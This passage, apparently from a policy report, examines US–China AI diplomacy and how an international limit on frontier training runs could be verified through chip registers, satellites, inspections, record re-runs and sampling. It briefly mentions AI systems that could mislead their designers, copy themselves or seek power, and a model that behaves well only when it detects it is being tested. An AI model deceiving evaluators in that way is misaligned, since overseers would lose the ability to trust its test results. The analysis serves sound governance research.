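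These versions would require different things of an army. If a general approved an operation in which 500 drones choose and attack their own targets, Bessent's last version would allow it, because a person launched the operation. His first version might require a person to approve each strike. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz) raises the same question and points out that the Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems.

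VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent was in a position to know what the presidents said, and Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI, so some exchange of this kind probably took place. Still, Bessent's account is much weaker evidence of a commitment than the nuclear statement, which both governments published. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

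On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed care. His position does not strictly contradict Xi's, because two countries can warn each other about accidents without a global regulator. But an agreement that slowed an American developer would be hard to reconcile with his opposition to "anything" that controls the technology. Xi did not offer to limit Chinese developers.

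The leaders' next chance to make the agreement more specific is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up most of their time. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* reports that the two governments were arguing in early December over Chinese business regulations and rare earth exports, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

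### China's proposals for global governance

China has made much broader proposals to the rest of the world. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for equal rights for every country to develop AI and supported a governing body under the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China presented the organization mainly as a way to share technology with developing countries and bring national rules closer together. EconoTimes reports that Xi again called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

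Many governments have good reason to like the idea of an AI organisation in Shanghai. Foreign models could harm countries such as Kenya and Brazil, which have no frontier developer and had no seat in the talks between Bessent and He. China would gain too, since the organisation would give it influence over technical standards and could increase demand for Chinese models. As China described it in 2025, the organisation had no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run, so a Chinese developer could ignore it as easily as an American one.

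The United States objects to global bodies on principle. Stan quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as supporting dialogue but rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, which it chairs this year, not to govern AI. In February 2026, 117 countries approved the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, while the United States and one other country voted against them. The panel reviews evidence and cannot regulate, so American opposition evidently extends beyond bodies that could restrict American companies.

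Some of the American worries are reasonable. UN negotiations are slow compared with the few months between model releases, and a body in which every government has a vote could endorse China's content controls as safety rules. But these are stronger arguments against a global regulator than against a shared definition of an incident or a common form for reporting one. The two governments have also supported each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the UN. China co-sponsored an American one on trustworthy AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries that July.

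### What scientists have agreed

Researchers from both countries have agreed on more detailed limits than their governments have. Their best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not seek undue power, substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It should not be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do these things. China's draft export list of October 2026 covers some of the same abilities, including self-copying and writing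 malicious code, but the overlap doesn't show that the scientists influenced the list.

In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for emergencies through measures such as registering models, disclosing information about them and agreeing on warning signs that would trigger action. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for developers to show that their models are safe before deployment, and for red lines that others could verify.

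In a longer-running series of unofficial meetings, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Each side has also published three reports on the meaning of AI terms, which would have been useful preparation for September. In August 2026 Chinese officials and scholars discussed AI with an American group that included the Asia Society, a non-profit, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

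These meetings continued during the two years without official talks, so people in both countries kept working on the same questions. The participants can agree more easily than governments, however, because they don't command armies or run export controls, and because researchers who worry about AI are more likely to attend. The red lines would also need numerical thresholds before anyone could enforce them. A developer, for example, would have to know how much help with a weapon counts as "substantial", and a foreign inspector would have to get the same answer from the same test.

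## How a limit on training could be checked across borders

Scientists from both countries have asked for red lines that others can verify, but foreign inspectors have no instrument that measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts this with inspections under a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that had identical first stages. Inspectors could tell the two apart by their neutron radiation, but a model's weights give off no such signal.

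Most proposals for an AI treaty limit or monitor the computing used in training, because chips are relatively easy to observe. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, calls computing one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI can't be built or run without it. But the amount of computing is only a proxy for how dangerous a system is. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write that an ideal agreement might depend on approving each developer's safety case, but that the field doesn't understand safety well enough for that.

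Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers in both countries must give notice and carry out agreed tests before starting any training run above 10^26 FLOP. On Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40% of their maximum speed, such a run takes about 8,000 chip-years. A developer could finish it in three months with about 32,000 chips. The chips would cost roughly $1.3 billion to install and draw about 32 megawatts, as much as a small town.

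No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several stricter ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop the development of superhuman AI for now. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training and track chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the treaty's thresholds with those of three other drafts. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Another draft sets the ban at 10^25, and the remaining two set it at 10^27 but require a licence from 10^25. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 320 H100s for three months, so MIRI's limit would be far harder to check than the one in this example.

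### Four ways to break the agreement

A developer could break the 10^26 rule in four ways, based on the scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It could declare a run and lie about what it involved. It could describe the run honestly but skip the tests. It could carry out an undeclared run on chips that the inspectors know about, or use chips that they don't know about. A developer that wanted to cheat would choose whichever way was hardest to detect, so strong checks on three of them achieve little if the fourth is easy to get away with.

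American developers have much more computing power than Chinese ones, so they would probably give most of the notices. Chinese inspectors would then have more to check in the United States than American inspectors would in China.

| Layer of checking | What it can detect | What it may expose | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and supply-chain records | New chips that go missing on the way to a data centre | Who owns how many chips, and where | Feasible for new chips; many older ones are untraced |
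| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Little beyond location and size | Usable now; weak below about 10 megawatts |
| Site inspections | Missing, extra or moved chips | Building layout and other work at the site | Practised in arms control; no AI agreement provides for them |
| Training records that inspectors can re-run | False accounts of a run | Weights, data and methods, unless the check is confidential | Research |
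| Network monitoring and limits | Undeclared training on known chips | Data passing between chips | Pilots on a few racks |
| Security features in chips | Almost any undeclared use of those chips | Little if secure, a great deal if hacked | Partly on sale, but probably too easy to hack |
| Protected reports by staff | Anything the staff know about | Secrets unrelated to the violation | Could start soonest; reliability unknown |

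### Finding the chips

A register of chips works best if it starts at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is possible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to an approved data centre. China would have to allow the same inspections at the factories that make Huawei's chips, and their operators might prefer to keep their output secret.

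Inspectors would then need to confirm that chips stay where the register lists them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studied location checks with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timing a chip's replies to a trusted server met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailed-in chips and satellite positioning fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

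Location checks on chips may become American law before any treaty requires them. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a version of it. But the act covers exported chips, and Chinese inspectors would mostly want to know about chips in the United States, such as those in Virginia and Texas.

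Satellites are the main way to look for undeclared data centres, and they can be used without the other country's permission. Data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits on about 2,000 square metres but produces about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs rows of cooling towers. Other buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found all but four of the data centres in its sample, and those four were below 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside.

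Electricity records have the same weakness for small sites, and inspectors would need to get them from the utilities. Even a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors can therefore use satellite and power data to decide where to look, but not to determine what a building's computers are doing.

Inspectors on site can count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check that nobody builds hidden rooms. The IAEA leaves behind cameras that reveal any tampering with them. Escorts from the host country have always limited what else nuclear inspectors can learn, but a data centre that trains a declared model may also run military programmes in the next hall.

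### Finding out what the chips did

Counting chips does not show whether they trained a model or answered customers' questions. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out without handing the model over. (The title refers to a language model called Chinchilla.)

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing declares a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. From time to time, each chip's built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model held in its memory, along with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the content. The laboratory keeps a record of the whole run, including its data, its settings and the weights at various stages. An American inspector picks a chip, reads the hash and asks for the matching part of the record. The two sides then repeat that part of the training on computers they both trust and see whether it gives the same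 result. If the laboratory can't produce a record that fits, the chip did something undeclared.

The laboratory will not want American inspectors to have access to its model weights. Baker and colleagues describe one possible solution, a shared computing site. The inspectors' side supplies and runs the machines, while the laboratory's side controls the building and lets almost no information out except a verdict of "pass" or "fail".

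This system has two serious gaps. A laboratory might forge a record that produces the right fingerprint but isn't the model's true history, and researchers don't yet have tests that reliably catch every such forgery. The chips also need secure software to save the fingerprints, but many of the hundreds of thousands already sold when Shavit wrote lacked the necessary hardware.

Other checks use separate devices, which inspectors can add to older chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, so a device on the network can record a sample of the traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared work. Power meters are a cruder check. If the declared runs account for only 70% of the electricity the chips used, the laboratory has to explain the rest. Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still serve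 customers but would be very slow at training a large model together.

Work on network monitoring has moved from theory to small trials. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record a cluster's traffic without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. It doesn't cover hidden clusters. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network recorders with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting equipment it builds, so the results from Lucid's test site should be better evidence. Both projects are far smaller than a cluster of 32,000 chips.

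The strongest network recorders would have to be placed between individual chips, and manufacturers would need to redesign some of the hardware there. The recorders also can't read encrypted traffic without the key.

In principle, chips could be designed to start only with approved software and to sign a certificate for each job they run. This would give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used, and some of the necessary features are already on sale. But those features were designed to keep out ordinary hackers, not a government that owns the chips and can take them apart in its own laboratory. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

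China also has reason to distrust these chips. An American company designs most of them, and China's internet regulator has already questioned the company about back doors. Beijing would have to rely on a security feature that the United States understood far better.

### Asking the people who work there

A large training run involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, without counting the electricians and builders. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees in private at regular intervals, offer rewards for reporting violations and keep the questions narrow enough to protect unrelated secrets. These measures could begin sooner than any that require new hardware.

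It is hard to say how well whistleblowing would work. Either country could treat an engineer who exposed a secret state project to foreign inspectors as a spy, and even a treaty promising protection might not reassure someone whose family lived there. A government could also restrict a secret run to a small group of trusted people. Keeping the group small gets easier as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people still have to install and repair the machines.

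### What 300 random checks can find

Inspectors can check a random sample of registered chips instead of examining every one. Suppose the two countries' registers contain 3.2 million chips and a developer uses 32,000 of them, or 1%, for an undeclared run. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 99% chance of not having been used in the run. The chance that none of 300 chosen chips was used in it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%, so checking 300 chips finds at least one that was used about 95% of the time.

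A larger register requires more checks because the chips in a hidden run make up a smaller share of it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with about 1.12 million attributed to China. If each chip is treated as equal to an H100, a hidden run of 32,000 chips would use almost 3% of the Chinese total, and about 100 checks would give the same 95% chance. If the chips could be anywhere in the world, inspectors would need about 1,900 checks, which is still manageable.

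A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If it used 8,000 of the 3.2 million chips for a year, inspectors who checked 300 chips once would have only a 53% chance of catching it. If they checked 300 every quarter, the chance would be back to 95% by the end of the year.

The timing of inspections matters more. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a violation discovered after the model has been trained and copied is discovered too late to serve as a warning. In the three-month run, the inspectors could check 100 chips at the end of each month instead of all 300 at the end of the run. They would then have a 63% chance of finding the run by the end of the first month and an 87% chance by the end of the second.

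These figures assume that the inspectors choose the serial numbers, that the owner can't swap chips before they arrive, and that a check always detects a chip used in prohibited training. If checks detected only half of those chips, 300 checks would succeed 78% of the time. Better software or more checks can raise that rate.

### Why sampling fails for unregistered chips

Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so they can't select a chip that isn't on it. If all 32,000 chips in the hidden run are unregistered, inspectors could check all 3.2 million registered chips and find nothing wrong. The 95% figure therefore applies only to registered chips.

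There are enough untraced chips to make this a practical problem. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. A million chips are enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Many of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but smuggled chips are less likely to appear on a voluntary register, and their number is estimated in Tavenner's article at over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025.

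The two countries could require owners to declare old chips when the agreement begins, and could track every new chip from the factory. The number of hidden chips would then shrink as old ones broke or became obsolete. In the first few years, inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips with satellites, sales records, spies and informants. A data centre with 32,000 H100s is well above the minimum size that satellites can usually recognise. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners deliberately disguised their data centres, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

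### Training at many small sites

A developer could also divide the run among 32 sites with 1,000 chips each. This would still break the agreement, which limits the total computing for a run wherever the chips are. The November export rule similarly adds up computing across linked sites, according to Katten. But each site would use only about one megawatt and would be hard to distinguish from a supermarket in satellite images.

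Dividing the run does not change the sampling calculation if the chips are registered, since a chip used in the run is just as likely to be chosen in a small building as in a large one. But it makes unregistered chips much harder to find. It also leaves the developer with slower connections between sites and requires 32 sets of builders, technicians and electricity contracts, any of which could reveal the run. Baker and colleagues therefore expect satellites to lose more of their effectiveness than supply-chain records and informants as training spreads out.

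Supply-chain records of AI chips would be of little use if developers learned to train frontier models on thousands of gaming computers. Baker and colleagues think that informants could still expose such a training run, because it would probably involve many people. Shavit leaves consumer machines out of his system because monitoring them would mean watching what people do at home.

### When the same model needs less computing

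A fixed threshold gets weaker as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with an eighth as much. A developer could then train it with 4,000 H100s in three months, or 1,000 in a year, without having to notify anyone.

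The two countries could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would bring more companies under the rule and make the smallest forbidden cluster harder to find. Eventually, satellites could no longer detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail well before the monitoring of known ones.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a particular capability out of reach permanently. They see verification as a way to learn about the newest models early and prepare defences before others catch up. On that view, a 10^26 rule might work for a few years, and its success would depend on how governments used that time.

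### Reinforcement learning and heavy use after training

The agreement would also have to define a "training run". Suppose a developer trains a model on text with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 8 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The total is 1.6 × 10^26, but the developer could describe this as two runs, each below the threshold. Counting all the computing that contributed to the final weights would prevent this. MIRI's draft instead sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model.

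Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise from outside. The model spends much of the time writing answers, which uses chips in about the same way as serving customers. A limit on connection speeds that blocks ordinary training might let some of this work through. Re-running recorded work would be a better check, since the weights change during reinforcement learning but not when a model is only answering questions.

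Training records don't cover the computing a developer uses after training ends. Many models give better answers when they reason for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies on the same problem. Daley notes that this extra computing can add new abilities without another training run. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and run on an enormous scale could be more dangerous than one trained with 10^26 FLOP and used sparingly. The two countries could also require notice of very large deployments, but monitoring would then reach much further into ordinary business.

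### What computing records cannot say about safeguards

The example requires agreed tests as well as notice, and computing records can't show whether a model passes the tests. Two models trained on the same chips for the same time could respond quite differently to a request for help with a cyberattack.

Somebody therefore has to test the model itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work treats certifying such tests as a separate goal from finding chips and ruling out large training runs. A confidential test would let a foreign inspector question a model without seeing its weights, and let the developer confirm that only the results were disclosed. UK AISI has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The two governments would still have to agree on which tests to use and what counts as a pass.

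They would also want to know that the model a company offers to the public is the one that passed. A prototype called FlashProve addresses part of this problem by producing a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, takes about 17 seconds. In tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, producing the proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, so a company could prove a random sample of its replies but not all of them.

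A proof of this kind identifies the model but does not show whether it is safe. A model might also behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. Even if it does not, a test of an open-weight model covers only the version the developer released, and users can remove that version's refusals on their own machines. The 10^26 agreement could require Moonshot to test its next large model before publishing it, but could not ensure that users in Brazil run the tested version.

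### Better inspection is also better spying

Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), list two difficulties for any AI agreement, both drawn from the history of arms control. Proving that nobody broke a rule is harder than proving that somebody did, and the openness that reassures one side can endanger the other.

Shavit draws hope from nuclear power, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, just as the same chips can train a medical model or one for cyberattacks. The IAEA nevertheless checks that countries use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes, and Shavit credits the system with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. But the IAEA can measure uranium, which doesn't become more explosive each year, whereas better algorithms let the same chips train more capable models.

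Daley's comparison with biology is less encouraging. A missile silo is large, fixed and has only one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, partly because governments wanted to protect commercial secrets and defence research. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it has both harmless and dangerous uses.

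Daley also warns that these problems make each other worse. If China fears that inspectors will learn how quickly it can assemble computing power, it will restrict what they see. American opponents of the agreement can then point to what the inspectors missed and demand more access, which makes China's fear more reasonable. Better AI tools for analysing the data help inspectors find violations, but also learn things they weren't supposed to.

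No calculation can settle how much access is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, but neither number was derived from seismology. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. In the AI example, negotiators might similarly argue over 100 checks a month or 300, although the real disagreement would be about how much risk each government accepts.

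Daley recommends that the two countries test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, and their methods later became part of the verification system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. That work took about two decades, which is far too long for a threshold that loses much of its meaning in two years.

### Certifying countries instead of laboratories

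An agreement between two countries does not bind a data centre in a third. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification as a solution. Countries would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. An international body would then examine each country's laws and regulators, rather than its companies, and certify the countries that met the standards.

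Member countries would penalise an uncertified country through trade. They would refuse to import products that rely on its AI, and would stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to it. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which puts pressure on countries with weak controls on money laundering.

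Suppose Malaysia hosted a large data centre and had no rule on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It could not be certified until it passed such a rule and showed that its regulators could enforce it. Without the certificate, it would lose access to new chips, and its companies would lose foreign customers for their AI products. Foreign inspectors would mainly audit Malaysian officials, so they would learn less about the companies' secrets. The loss of trade could also be the penalty that, in the earlier payoff examples, stops a country from cheating when cheating brings a large advantage.

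The scheme works best on countries that need the members' trade. If the United States and China both joined, few others could bear the loss of trade from staying out. If one of them refused, the members would have to stop buying AI products from one of the world's two largest economies, and many would look for an excuse not to. A powerful country might also win certification with good laws that it didn't enforce. The proposal also doesn't cover military AI, which includes the projects that the two governments fear most. Certification would therefore complement the checks on chips and training runs, which would still be needed to find out whether a country's regulators are telling the truth.

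Neither China nor the United States could easily qualify today. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of frontier models, since several ministries, the security services and the army all have a claim to the role. The American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete, and agencies are competing for control of it. If a Beijing laboratory gave notice of a training run, it isn't clear which American office would receive it, or who in China would be responsible for the tests.

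### Objections from critics in both countries

Critics often complain that tracking AI chips would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends "Plan A", a proposal under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections. It compares this with American rules for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies also have to register, without turning the country into a dictatorship. The comparison is fair for the register, especially if home computers are left out. It works less well for another part of Plan A, software that would eventually let either government stop the chips in a data centre, because no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would reduce the danger of abuse but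 also make a quick response harder.

Others object that the tools aren't ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, agrees. It adds that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be switched on again for permitted work. The limit in the 10^26 example is less strict than a pause, so the two countries could begin with notices, a register and visits, and add technical checks as they matured. Until then, the countries would have to accept a substantial chance of missing a determined cheat.

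A harder objection is that the leading country may not want an agreement. Daley thinks advance notice is attractive only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that believed it was months away from a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to keep its largest training run secret.

Chinese scientists have supported verification in principle. In a statement from the Venice dialogue in September 2024, signatories including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University asked governments to fund research into ways of checking safety claims made by developers and potentially by other states. China's official policy is that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and an agreement could conflict with that in practice. A rule that required only notice and tests would leave China free to catch up, but a cap enforced while American chip controls remained in place could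 make its disadvantage permanent. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask for access to chips in return for letting inspectors count them. Shavit's proposal would allow such a bargain, since he suggests that reliable checks on how China used its chips could let Washington relax its export controls.
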